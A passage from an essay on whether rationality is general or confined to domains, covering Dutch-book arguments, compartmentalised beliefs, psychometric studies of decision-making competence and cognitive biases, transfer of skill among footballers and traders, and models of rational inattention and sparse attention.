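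The third premise is the doubtful one, because people can fail to apply a rule they understand. The man who went upstairs to use his computer during a power cut understood electricity, but his knowledge did not come to mind. Other people see that a rule applies and ignore it because they dislike the answer. On Davidson's account of accepting a principle, someone can accept the rule that beliefs should fit all the available evidence without always following it, but it makes no sense to say that they accept it and hardly ever follow it. A scientist who looks for evidence about leaking pipes, train times and her children's fevers, and makes an exception only for spirits, probably understands the rule and is breaking it. Yudkowsky's diagnosis fits someone who never checks anything except in a laboratory.

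A prompt can show whether someone lacks an ability or only fails to apply it. If the shepherd can count the apples after being told "do what you do with the sheep", he could already count and only failed to see that he should. If he still can't, he has learned a routine for sheep. Similarly, the scientist might be able to explain, when asked, why a feeling of certainty is poor evidence about spirits.

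Yudkowsky can reply that his scientist does more than forget. She defends the exception on principle, which suggests that her understanding is incomplete. But she may still understand more than the ritual. Someone who knew only the ritual would struggle whenever an experiment went wrong in a new way, whereas a good experimenter can work out which precaution failed and design another. Her record in the laboratory is better evidence about her work there than her belief in spirits is. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality, takes a milder view than Yudkowsky: uneven performance weakens appeals to authority, but someone with an obviously false belief may still be worth learning from.

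His example of an economist who buys a lottery ticket every week is weaker. He asks whether she really understands expected utility. If a $2 ticket returns $1 on average, buying it is a poor way to make money, but she may think a week of daydreaming is worth the other dollar. We could conclude that she misunderstands expected utility only if we knew she bought the ticket as an investment.

None of this applies to a scientist who has never studied religion and has no opinion about spirits, because she isn't exempting anything from the need for evidence.

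### A sure loss from two fragments

The third argument does not depend on what an agent understands. Suppose a shopkeeper reads the forecast in her office and gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6. At home that evening, she sees a clear sky and, without thinking of the forecast, gives no rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6. Each fragment of her beliefs is coherent by itself, because the office fragment gives no rain 0.4 and the home fragment gives rain 0.4, so the probabilities in each add up to 1.

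In each place she will pay 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if she is right, which is a fair price by the probabilities she has there. A bookmaker sells her one bet in the office and the other at home:

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain, bought in the office | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Bet on no rain, bought at home | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Total | −0.20 | −0.20 |

She loses 0.20 whatever the weather. In general, if she pays *p* for the bet on rain and *q* for the bet on no rain, exactly one of them returns 1, so her result is

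1 − p − q

If *p* and *q* add up to less than 1, the bookmaker can buy the bets from her instead. She then receives *p* + *q* and must pay out 1, so she again loses for certain. She avoids this only if the two numbers add up to exactly 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Ludwig describes a similar problem for circular preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may pay a penny for each exchange and end up with what they started with.

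One reply is that the shopkeeper is sure to lose only if someone can trade with both fragments. A bookmaker who meets her only in her office can sell her a bet on rain, but she may win it. Davidson also doubts that a Dutch book proves much by itself, because showing that an agent would accept all the bets requires "plenty of questionable assumptions".

However, ordinary business can produce a sure loss without a bookmaker. Suppose the shopkeeper orders umbrellas from the office for $60, which will sell for $100 if it rains and be worthless otherwise. At home she orders ice cream for $60, which will sell for $100 if it stays dry and melt otherwise. She loses $20 whether or not it rains, even though nobody has set out to exploit her. The loss arises because, under both fragments, she spends the same money on the same event.

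If two shopkeepers placed these orders, they would also lose $20 between them, but we would not call either irrational for disagreeing with the other. The loss counts against a single agent because one person pays for both orders and could have compared them. It is therefore a reason to integrate beliefs that affect the same funds, but much less of a reason to integrate beliefs whose consequences never combine.

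Consistency also doesn't guarantee a better result. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.6, so the umbrellas break even on average and the whole loss comes from the ice cream. If the shopkeeper settled on 0.6 for rain everywhere, she would stop ordering ice cream and lose nothing on average. If she settled on 0.5, she would order neither and would also lose nothing. But if she settled on 0.4, she would order only ice cream. She would then be coherent and no longer certain to lose, but she would still lose the same average of $20.

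No one can make a Dutch book against pure ignorance. A surgeon who has no probabilities for bond prices and refuses to bet on them offers no inconsistent odds. If she did buy a bond, a dishonest seller might still take advantage of her, but she would lose money because she lacked knowledge, and making her existing beliefs consistent would not prevent that.

### When joining beliefs up makes things worse

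These arguments suggest that an agent should connect its beliefs wherever it can. Salamon (2010), in *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*, largely agrees, but explains why agents fail to do this. Compartmentalisation occurs when information in one part of the mind doesn't reach others. Some of it is accidental, because no agent can revisit every belief after each new piece of evidence. People who have learned the relevant rule of logic still get the card test wrong, and people who don't believe in ghosts still feel afraid in a haunted house.

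Other barriers persist because they bring some reward. A person who has typed with two fingers for years may decide that the method works fine, which spares them the effort of learning another. Someone with an unpaid bill avoids thinking about it because the thought is unpleasant, and it grows more unpleasant the longer they wait. Salamon recommends making such thoughts concrete and less painful, for instance by replacing a vague task with a definite next step. These barriers are closer to refusal than to ignorance, even if the person never consciously refuses.

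In a later comment, Salamon accepts that removing barriers can be dangerous. Someone who believes in hell but seldom thinks about it behaves much like anyone else, but if they work out what the belief implies, they may let fear govern everything they do. The barrier limits the damage, as watertight compartments do in a ship. She advises people not to let a new claim overwrite what they already know from experience, and to ask what most others would do in their place.

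*Reason as memetic immune disorder* (Goetz, 2009) is mainly about this danger. Goetz observes that adult converts to a religion are often more zealous than people who grew up in it. People raised in the religion have learned which commandments everyone ignores, while a convert may read the scriptures and try to obey them. Goetz compares the shared habit of ignoring certain commandments to immunity against a disease. Reasoning can remove this immunity and leave the dangerous belief in place, so an intelligent person may do something worse than a less thoughtful one would.

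Goetz's evidence is thin. As a reader of the post pointed out, converts choose their religion and may have been zealous to begin with. Goetz also cites a 2005 study in which more than half of 75 Muslim terrorists had attended Western colleges, and suggests that they learned there to follow beliefs to their conclusions. Their attendance does not show that college changed how they reasoned.

One of Goetz's own examples counts against his argument. Americans long professed that all people were equal while keeping slaves and denying women the vote. Goetz presents this as a blind spot that limited the effects of a powerful belief, but the people harmed by the blind spot needed others to take the belief more seriously.

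*Buckets and memetic immune disorders* restates the danger in terms of logic. Someone who believes P and becomes convinced that P implies Q may feel compelled to believe Q, even if P was a mistake. But the implication requires only that they be at least as confident of Q as of P, as in Elga and Rayo's chain of obvious steps. Suppose a convert is 70 per cent confident that every line of a scripture is a command to be obeyed, and 10 per cent confident that he should stone adulterers. Once he notices that the first implies the second, he has to become more confident about stoning or less confident about the scripture. Goetz's advice to take notice when a conclusion seems repulsive makes sense because the repulsion may reflect good reasons for doubting the premise.

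The convert's mistake is to accept the conclusion because he trusts the scripture, without asking whether his doubts about the conclusion should make him trust the scripture less. A fully coherent agent would weigh both. But no finite agent can connect all its beliefs at once, so each new connection may leave it temporarily worse off, even though full coherence would be better.

### Compartments that nobody built

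Beliefs about different domains often stay separate without any effort, because connecting them takes work. Most pairs of beliefs have no useful bearing on each other, and finding the few that do is a skill. Talk of compartments can suggest that a person is actively keeping beliefs apart, but someone who lacks this skill has not hidden anything from themselves.

In an informal survey, two students telephoned 30 people and asked what would happen to a pen dropped on the Moon. 47 per cent said it would fall. The students reminded those who got it wrong that the Apollo astronauts had walked on the Moon, and asked why the astronauts had not floated off. About a fifth changed their answer, and about half said the astronauts were wearing heavy boots.

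The people who changed their minds already knew the fact they needed but had not connected it with the pen, while those who mentioned boots made the connection but did not know enough about gravity to use it properly. The survey is too small to tell us much about how common either failure is, but it shows why a reminder will not always be enough. Someone who can't tell which rules carry over from one subject to another may do better to learn each subject separately than to rely on a misleading analogy.

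This account fits the surgeon who has never thought about how drug prices affect a patient's recovery. The surgeon with the theory about spring bonds also lacks knowledge, but she knows what evidence is, because she asks for it before she prescribes a new drug. If a colleague points this out and she still says bonds are different, she has seen the connection and rejected it.

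## Whether good reasoning carries over between domains

If rationality were a single capacity, people who avoided one kind of mistake would tend to avoid others too. Psychologists test this by giving the same people several kinds of problem and comparing their scores. They usually report a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, which is a quarter for a correlation of 0.5.

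### Decision-making competence

Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007), in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, gave adults seven kinds of task. Researchers later dropped one of them as unreliable, which leaves six:

- Framing: people choose between saving 600 of 1,200 endangered animals for certain and a 75 per cent chance of saving 800. Later they face a similar choice in terms of animals lost. They score well if their answers don't change with the wording.
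- Sunk costs: someone is full after a few bites of a dessert they have paid for. The right answer is to stop eating.
- Confidence: people mark statements as true or false and say how sure they are. They score well if their average confidence matches the percentage they get right.
- Decision rules: people read a rule, such as "only a very high rating for reliability will do", and pick the DVD player that fits it.
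- Risk: people estimate the chance that they will have a car accident in the next year and, separately, the chance that they won't. The two should add up to 100 per cent.
- Social norms: people estimate how many of their peers think it is sometimes acceptable to steal, and researchers compare this with what the peers say.

People who did well on one task tended to do somewhat better on the others, so the researchers combined the results into an overall score. UBC Sauder's *Adult Decision Making Competence*, a business school's summary of the test, reports a correlation of 0.61 between this score and Raven's matrices, a visual-pattern intelligence test.

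The researchers also asked people which of 41 bad outcomes they had experienced in the past ten years, from sunburn blisters to bankruptcy. They counted only outcomes that could have happened to the person, so someone who had never flown got no credit for never missing a flight. The overall score correlated at 0.29 with avoiding these outcomes, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation. The relationship remained after they controlled for intelligence.

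*Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015) examines 41 outcomes separately, using data from 360 people in Pittsburgh. The higher-scoring half had lower rates of 33 of them, and its rates were lower by an average of 7.5 percentage points across all 41. After adjusting for age and social class, good decision-making seemed to help most with avoiding eviction, foreclosure, school suspension, repeated speeding tickets and leaving a job within a week. These outcomes come from different parts of life, which is some evidence for a general capacity. But higher scorers were also more likely to owe over $5,000 on credit cards, and the outcomes were self-reported. Social class is also hard to separate from competence, since its correlation with the test score was about 0.5.

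### How stable the skills are

Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, followed 146 people who took a youth version of the test at 19 and the adult version at 30. The two overall scores correlated at 0.50, or 0.33 after controlling for cognitive ability. This is a strong relationship over eleven years, but scores on the separate tasks were much less stable.

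To interpret those results, we need to know how reliable each task was. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Researchers often estimate it from how well the questions within a task agree. If two tests have reliabilities *a* and *b*,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(a × b)

When participants were 19, the sunk-cost task had only two questions and a reliability of 0.13, and the framing task had a reliability of 0.19. Even if people's true abilities on the two tasks were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would be only √(0.13 × 0.19), or about 0.16. A general capacity could therefore exist without producing a strong correlation between the scores.

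The last column below uses the formula to estimate how stable each skill would have looked with perfectly reliable tests.

| Task | Reliability at 19 | Reliability at 30 | Correlation over 11 years | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rules | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Sunk costs | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Framing | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Social norms | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
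| Risk | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Confidence | 0.76 | 0.80 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The corrections are rough, especially for sunk costs, because a small error in a reliability of 0.13 changes the result a lot. They still show that poor measurement could explain most of the apparent instability in how people deal with sunk costs, but cannot explain the result for confidence. The youth version of the confidence test asked about drugs, alcohol, sexual health and general knowledge, while the adult version asked about things like money and health. Some people may know the limits of their knowledge on some subjects and not on others, although the skill itself could also have changed over the eleven years.

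Adding questions usually makes a test more reliable. The standard formula predicts a reliability of 0.43 for the sunk-cost test if it had ten questions of the same quality instead of two. The adult version, which has ten questions and a finer scale for answers, reached 0.55. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* reports poor reliability in one study of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. It attributes this mainly to having too few questions, and uses 24 in the next study.

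### Whether one factor explains the scores

Factor analysis is a statistical method for checking whether a few underlying abilities could explain the correlations among many tests. Parker and colleagues found that a single factor fitted their data well. They estimated the reliability of the overall adult score at 0.81, although the average correlation between tasks was only 0.15.

These figures are compatible because a score can be reliable without measuring just one thing. A score that added people's height to their spelling marks would be very reliable, but nobody would think that height and spelling were one ability. If the six tasks were equally good measures of a single capacity, a score combining them would measure that capacity with a reliability of

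6 × 0.15 / (1 + 5 × 0.15) = 0.51

The rest of the 0.81 comes from skills specific to particular tasks. The overall score therefore summarizes someone's performance on this test reasonably well, but it is a weaker measure of anything the tasks have in common.

Other studies found more than one component. Liang and Zou (2018), in *Validation of Adult Decision-Making Competence in Chinese college students*, tested 364 students and confirmed a two-factor structure that had appeared in the 2007 data. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2012), in *Explaining adult age differences in decision-making competence*, found that older adults did worse than younger adults on tasks that required quick reasoning but at least as well on some that benefited from experience, a pattern that a single ability would not produce.

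The best evidence against a single factor comes from *Individual differences in cognitive biases* (Teovanovic, Knezevic and Stankov, 2015), in which 243 undergraduates took tests of seven biases, including anchoring (staying too close to a number one has just seen), hindsight bias and overconfidence. All but the hindsight test had reliabilities above 0.70, yet the correlations between biases were below 0.20. Correcting for reliabilities of 0.70 would raise a correlation of 0.20 only to 0.20 / 0.70, or about 0.29, so poor measurement cannot explain the lack of a strong common factor.

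A study of undergraduates could find a weak correlation between reasoning tasks even if the correlation in the general public is moderate, because undergraduates differ less from one another in ability, which tends to lower correlations. Results may also depend on the choice of tasks. In *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, Berthet and de Gardelle (2023) observe that studies with more varied tasks have tended to find several factors. If every task in a test requires careful reading and some arithmetic, people who are good at both will do well throughout, whatever else the tasks measure.

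Many studies cannot show whether biases are unrelated or just badly measured. Berthet and de Gardelle reviewed 108 studies. Of the 78 that used several questions per bias, only 14 reported how reliable their scores were. Reported reliability was usually above 0.70, but it was often low for framing and sunk costs. *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* used 13 familiar tasks, each with one correct answer and three biased ones. The combined scores had very low internal consistency. Because there was only one question per bias, this could mean that the biases have little in common, or that one question is a poor measure of a person's susceptibility to a bias.

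### How much of it is intelligence

A common factor in these tests might simply be intelligence. To find out, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality to 331 people aged 18 to 35. One rationality test was the card task again, with rules such as that every card with an A has an even number on its back. People had to choose the two cards that could reveal an A with an odd number. The other three tests were about probability:

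- Conjunctions: after reading about Linda, who sounds like a feminist, people say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Only the first can be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.
- Stereotypes: people read a description that sounds like a man, chosen at random from 4 men and 996 women, and say which sex the person probably is.
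- Diagnosis: people work out how likely a patient is to have a disease after a positive test. If 1 per cent of people have it and the test is right 99.5 per cent of the time, the answer is only about 67 per cent.

On the diagnosis test, people who did better on the other tests gave answers further from the correct ones. Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge that this could count against a general ability to be rational, but they left the test out of their main analysis because including it would have made the common factor hard to interpret. The factor they report therefore makes performance look more consistent across tests than their full results do.

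That factor accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the conjunction test, 33 per cent in the stereotype test and 11 per cent in the card test. The factor seems to be mostly skill with probabilities. After correction for unreliability, the correlations also show a closer link between the two probability tests, conjunction and stereotype (about 0.87), than between the conjunction and card tests (0.43). The 0.43 may be a poor estimate, because people solved an average of less than one of the ten card problems.

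The rationality factor correlated at 0.54 with general intelligence, so the two shared 29 per cent of their variation. A model that treated them as the same fitted the data significantly worse. Part of the overlap seems to come from attention control, the ability to keep a goal in mind and suppress an automatic response. For example, someone who feels that Linda must be a feminist has to set that impression aside before comparing the two statements.

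Other research disagrees about how much of the variation in people's reasoning intelligence explains. The British Psychological Society article *What intelligence tests miss* reports correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and separate tasks of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. In *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, Erceg, Galić and Bubić found a weak common factor in two studies, most of which could be explained by numeracy and a willingness to consider evidence against one's own opinions. By contrast, Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports research suggesting that irrationality may be little more than another sign of low intelligence.

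Current evidence suggests that people differ in a general ability that helps with many kinds of reasoning, but that this ability leaves much of their performance on any one task unexplained. This doesn't fully answer whether rationality is confined to domains, for two reasons. First, a correlation between tasks depends on differences between people. Nearly all adults can count both sheep and apples, so their scores would hardly vary and the correlation would be close to zero, even though the skill is completely general. Second, most of these studies vary the type of error rather than the subject matter, and someone could both fall for sunk costs and misjudge probabilities in every part of life.

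### The same error on different subjects

A more direct test is to look for one type of error across several subjects. Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich did this in 2003 with myside bias, the tendency to generate and judge arguments in a way that favours one's existing beliefs. They asked 112 university students to write arguments for and against their own position on three issues. On every issue, the students wrote more arguments for their side than against it. But students who were especially one-sided on one issue were no more likely than others to be especially one-sided on another. Cognitive ability was also unrelated to how biased they were.

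Stanovich has argued that myside bias, the tendency to favor evidence for one's own view, depends more on how strongly someone holds a particular belief than on what kind of thinker they are. A surgeon might then weigh the evidence on a new drug carefully and the evidence on immigration badly, because she holds her views on immigration more strongly.

Unreliable measurement is again a possible explanation, since each issue had only one score and a count of arguments is a rough measure of bias. Toplak and Stanovich also found some evidence of a general influence. Students in later years were less biased than those in earlier years, even after adjusting for age and ability. Students may have learned at university to consider the other side on any subject, although the most one-sided students may also have been more likely to leave.

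### Footballers in the laboratory

Transfer means applying good reasoning learned in one domain to another. Professional footballers are a good test of transfer because penalty kicks reward a skill that game theory describes exactly. A kicker who always shoots to the same side is easy to stop, so kickers and goalkeepers both need to be unpredictable. In a study of 1,417 penalties from professional matches, the economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that players mixed their choices much as the theory requires.

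In 2008 Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij gave professional players in Spain a card game with the same structure as a penalty but no mention of football. Each player chose one of two cards, A or B, and the table shows how likely the player in the kicker's role was to win:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker plays A | 60% | 95% |
| Kicker plays B | 90% | 70% |

Suppose the kicker plays A with probability *p*. The opponent cannot exploit this if both replies give the kicker the same chance of winning:

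0.60p + 0.90(1 − p) = 0.95p + 0.70(1 − p)

This gives *p* = 4/11, or about 36 per cent, and the kicker then wins 79 per cent of the time whatever the opponent does. This is called minimax play, because it limits the damage the best opponent can do. By a similar calculation, the opponent should play A about 45 per cent of the time. Each choice also has to be independent of earlier ones, since an opponent could easily predict a player who alternated.

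Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported that the professionals came very close to minimax play, both in this game and in a more complicated one with four cards, while university students did not. The professionals were very unlikely to have known the algebra, so they seemed to have applied a skill learned on the pitch to an unfamiliar game.

John Wooders examined the same data in 2010 and reached a different conclusion. Professionals who played a card too often in the first half of the session tended to play it too rarely in the second. For example, a player who chose A half the time at first and 23 per cent of the time later would average about 36 per cent, which matches the theory, but a watchful opponent could exploit the imbalance in each half. The frequencies also varied too little from one professional to another for random play. In these respects the students were closer to the theory than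 the professionals.

In new experiments published the same year, Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley tested American professional footballers, world-class poker players, bridge professionals and students, and found that none of the four groups generally played close to minimax. The professionals also showed little hidden skill when they played against a computer that followed a fixed pattern. Levitt and colleagues concluded that the professionals had most likely failed to transfer their skill from a familiar setting to an unfamiliar one.

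These results leave the case for transfer weak. Wooders's reanalysis undermines the original finding, and the later experiments did not reproduce it with people who had at least as much practice at being unpredictable. Footballers may need cues from the pitch to randomise, such as the run-up and the goalkeeper's stance, which are absent from a card game.

### Traders and unfamiliar goods

The evidence from markets is more favourable to transfer. It concerns the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more because they own it. In 2003 List reported an experiment at a sports-card show with 74 dealers and 74 ordinary visitors. He gave each person one of two sports souvenirs at random and offered to exchange it for the other. About half should have received the one they liked less and wanted to swap.

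Experienced traders behaved almost as though ownership made no difference. Around 45 per cent of the dealers swapped, compared with 23 per cent of the visitors. Among the visitors, 14 of the 30 who traded most often swapped (47 per cent), but only 3 of the other 44 did (7 per cent).

These people were used to trading sports souvenirs, so the experiment did not show whether their experience would affect how they traded other goods. In a second study, published in 2004, List tested more than 375 people at a similar market, using mugs and chocolate bars. As before, inexperienced visitors tended to keep whatever they had received, while dealers and experienced visitors showed little or no endowment effect. List concluded that the experienced traders had learned something that carried over to other goods.

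The comparison does not prove that trading caused the difference, because people who get less attached to their possessions may be more likely to take up trading. In 2010 Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard addressed this by making some people trade in a practice stage and letting others choose whether to trade. Those forced to trade showed no endowment effect afterwards, but the others did. Engelmann and Hollard suggest that practice removes people's uncertainty about trading itself.

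This may explain why traders did better than footballers. Accepting a fair exchange for a mug is much like accepting one for a baseball card, so a trader who has stopped worrying about such exchanges has nothing new to learn. A footballer has to recognise that a card game requires the same unpredictability as a penalty, and then be unpredictable without the usual cues.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

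Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors in expert judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts whose quick judgements were impressively good. In 2009 they compared their evidence and agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition:

- The environment must contain regular connections between cues that the expert can observe and what happens next.
- The expert must have had enough practice to learn those connections, with quick and clear feedback.

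Chess players and experienced firefighters meet both conditions. A fire commander who feels that a floor is about to give way may be responding to heat and sound without being able to say so. People who pick shares or forecast distant political events do not meet them both, because the available cues predict too little. Simple statistical formulas often do better than human judges when cues are this weak.

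The conditions apply to tasks rather than whole professions. Kahneman and Klein describe expertise as fractionated: a professional can be skilled at some parts of a job and poor at others. An anaesthetist usually finds out within minutes whether a dose was right, while a radiologist may never learn whether a diagnosis was correct. A surgeon who rarely sees patients after they recover might judge bleeding very well but be poor at predicting how a patient will be living five years later.

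People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for predicting typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between examinations, and so infected the people he predicted would fall ill. His predictions kept coming true, and he would not have learned from his own experience that he was the cause.

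An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their expertise applies to a task. Someone who moves from a predictable task to an unpredictable one may feel just as sure as before. This makes limited expertise more dangerous than ordinary ignorance when the expert doesn't notice where it ends.

### Consistent choice across kinds of decision

Economists have a test of rationality that needs no correct answers, only a record of what someone could afford and what they chose. If a shopper buys one basket when another would have cost less, she presumably prefers the first. She violates the test if her other choices imply the opposite, as in this example:

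| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket bought | Amount spent | Price of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 5 loaves | $12 | $9 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 apples, 2 loaves | $12 | $9 |

In week 1 she could have bought the week 2 basket and had $3 left, so she seems to prefer the basket with more bread. In week 2 she could have bought the week 1 basket and had $3 left, so she seems to prefer the one with more apples. No stable preference can explain both choices if more food is always better for her. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a set of choices has no such conflicts, whether between two choices or in a longer cycle, some utility function always fits it.

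Economists measure how serious a violation is by how much of the budget they would have to ignore to remove it. The shopper passed up a basket that cost 9/12 of what she spent, so her score is 0.75, where 1 is perfectly consistent.

Syngjoo Choi and colleagues used this test in 2014 with 1,182 Dutch adults. In each of 25 decisions, people divided money between two accounts. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to be chosen. The average score was about 0.88. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, and this relationship held after the researchers controlled for many other differences between households. Choi and colleagues conclude that the test measures an ability that applies across domains. The result supports this conclusion, since saving over a lifetime is very different from dividing money on a screen, but wealth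 might also give people the time and education to choose more consistently.

Someone can score high on a consistency test and still choose badly. A shopper who spent all her money on bread every week would be perfectly consistent, even if she were short of vitamins. The tenant from the desert could also pass by comparing rent and commute the same way each time, because the test cannot detect a variable the tenant always leaves out.

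Someone can also be consistent within each domain but inconsistent across them. Suppose a commuter pays $10 for a faster train that saves an hour, then drives an extra hour to save $5 on groceries. The train choice makes sense if an hour is worth at least $10 to her, and the grocery choice if it is worth at most $5. Unless she enjoys the drive, the two choices together waste $5, since they save no time overall. She could make similar choices consistently within each domain, so testing her travel and shopping decisions separately would not reveal the inconsistency.

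This limits what we can learn from a 2023 study in which Yiting Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, a language model long since replaced by newer ones. It divided budgets in four domains: risk, time, gifts to others and food. In every domain, it scored higher for consistency than a comparison group of 347 people. Its scores fell when the researchers described the prices differently or had it choose from a list of options instead of dividing the budget freely. It was therefore consistent across domains but not across descriptions, which is close to failing the framing task, the first in this section's list.

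In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a single ranking could explain a language model's choices across subjects. They asked a range of models to choose between pairs of possible events, from personal gifts to political changes. Larger and more capable models produced fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a single utility function predicted their choices better. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, and treated a model that picked whichever came first as indifferent between them. This is a reasonable way to estimate a ranking, but it counts some sensitivity to the order of the options as a lack of preference, so it may make the models look more consistent than they are.

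## Whether the choice of variables and weights can itself be rational

If a tenant reasons perfectly from rent and commute but rents a damp flat, any fault must lie in which variables the tenant considered or how the tenant weighted them. Like any other choice, this one can be made for good or bad reasons.

Two theories in economics hold that an agent can rationally leave out something relevant, because attention takes effort. In both, the agent decides what to attend to by weighing the likely benefit against that effort.

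### Paying for information

In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims proposed treating information as something an agent buys, at a price that depends on how much uncertainty it removes. He measured uncertainty by entropy. If the possible answers to a question have probabilities *p*, the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

An agent that is certain of the answer has an entropy of 0. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, and a coin that lands heads four times in five has 0.50. In the theory economists call rational inattention, the agent's payoff falls by λ for each unit by which it expects to reduce its entropy.

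Suppose a tenant can stay where she is or move to a new flat, which will be better by 1 if it is dry and worse by 1 if it is damp. There is a 1 in 5 chance that it is dry. If λ is 0.5, finding out for certain lowers her payoff by 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25. Knowing the answer raises it by only 0.2 on average, because she would move one time in five and be better off by 1. A full inspection is therefore not worthwhile, though a quick look might be.

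In 2015 Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out how an agent that buys information in this way will choose. When the options have values *v*, it picks option *i* with probability

P(i | v) = P⁰(i) × e^(vᵢ/λ) ÷ Σⱼ P⁰(j) × e^(vⱼ/λ)

Here P⁰(i) is how often the agent picks option *i* on average, across all the situations it might face. The agent sets these averages too, at whatever levels make its whole policy best. If information is cheap, it nearly always finds the best option. If information is expensive, it mostly follows its averages whatever the facts are. For the tenant, the formula gives these results:

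| Price of information (λ) | Chance she moves if the flat is dry | Chance she moves if it is damp | Average gain after paying for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 93% | 0.4% | 0.079 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 1.6% | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

In the last row she turns the flat down without looking at it, although it might have suited her better. In the middle row she sometimes moves into a damp flat, because ruling that out completely would take too much effort. Neither result is irrational on this theory.

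Fox and Tishby (2015), in *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, derive a formula of the same form for an agent that acts only on its latest observation. They note that "soft-max", a common rule for making a machine's choices partly random, is the special case in which every action has the same average probability.

Rational inattention in its original form determines how much an agent should know, but not which variables it should ignore. Suppose the best action is a weighted sum of many variables, and the agent's loss is the square of its error. The agent then responds too weakly to every variable by the same proportion, perhaps 80 per cent as strongly as it should to rent, commute and damp alike, because the penalty for information depends only on how much the agent learns about the best action, not on which variables the information comes from.

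### A rule for what to ignore

*A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (Gabaix, 2014) specifies which variables an agent considers. The agent first decides how much attention to give each variable, then acts as though its simplified picture were true.

Let *xᵢ* be the distance of variable *i* from its usual value, and *bᵢ* the amount by which the best action changes when *xᵢ* rises by 1. The best action is then the sum of all the *bᵢxᵢ*. The agent loses half the square of its distance from that action. If it gives a variable attention *mᵢ*, between 0 and 1, it acts as though the variable stood at *mᵢxᵢ*. An agent that ignores a variable therefore assumes its usual value. The rule for attention follows in four steps:

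1. The agent's action is the sum of the *bᵢmᵢxᵢ*, so it misses the best action by the sum of the bᵢ(1 − mᵢ)xᵢ.
2. If the variables are independent and average 0, the errors from different variables do not interact on average. The expected loss from variable *i* is ½bᵢ²σᵢ²(1 − mᵢ)², where σᵢ² is its variance.
3. If attention costs *k* per unit, the agent minimises ½bᵢ²σᵢ²(1 − mᵢ)² + kmᵢ.
4. A little more attention reduces the loss at the rate bᵢ²σᵢ²(1 − mᵢ) and costs *k*. These are equal when mᵢ = 1 − k/(bᵢ²σᵢ²). If that figure is negative, even the first bit of attention costs more than it saves, and the agent pays none.

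The rule is therefore

mᵢ = the larger of 0 and 1 − k/(bᵢ²σᵢ²)

Attention rises with how much the variable should affect the action and with how much it varies. With *k* = 0.5, three variables might come out as follows:

| b² × variance | Attention | Expected loss that remains | Cost of attention | Expected loss if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.031 | 0.438 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
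| 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

The agent perceives all three variables and could use the third, but it considers only two because full attention to the third would cost 0.5 and prevent a loss of only 0.125. The rule also changes the variables' weights, since the agent acts as though each *bᵢ* were *bᵢmᵢ*.

The form of the attention cost determines whether an agent should ignore any variable completely. If the cost rose with the square of attention, the agent would give the three variables attention of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and ignore none. Gabaix prefers a cost proportional to attention because the agent then drops minor variables but still responds smoothly to the others. He acknowledges that no experiment has established the exact shape of the cost.

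The rule also makes an agent's answers depend on how it receives the facts. Suppose wages have risen by 8 per cent and prices by 6 per cent, so real wages have risen by 2 per cent. An agent that usually expects no change in either, and gives full attention to wages but half to prices, will estimate real wage growth at 8 − 3 = 5 per cent. If someone gives it the real figure, it can answer 2 per cent. Gabaix regards this as a strength because people do make such mistakes. That helps the theory describe people, but it makes the theory harder to accept as a standard of rationality, since the agent gives two answers to the same question.

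An agent can also do best by ignoring a variable that matters just as much as one it uses. Soloviev and Halpern (2020) give an example in *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment*, restated here with heaters. A flat stays warm if either of its two heaters works, and each works with probability ½. The tenant has time for two tests, and each test is right three times in four. Renting a warm flat is worth 1 to her, renting a cold one −16, and walking away 0, so she should rent only if she is more than 94.1 per cent sure that the flat is warm.

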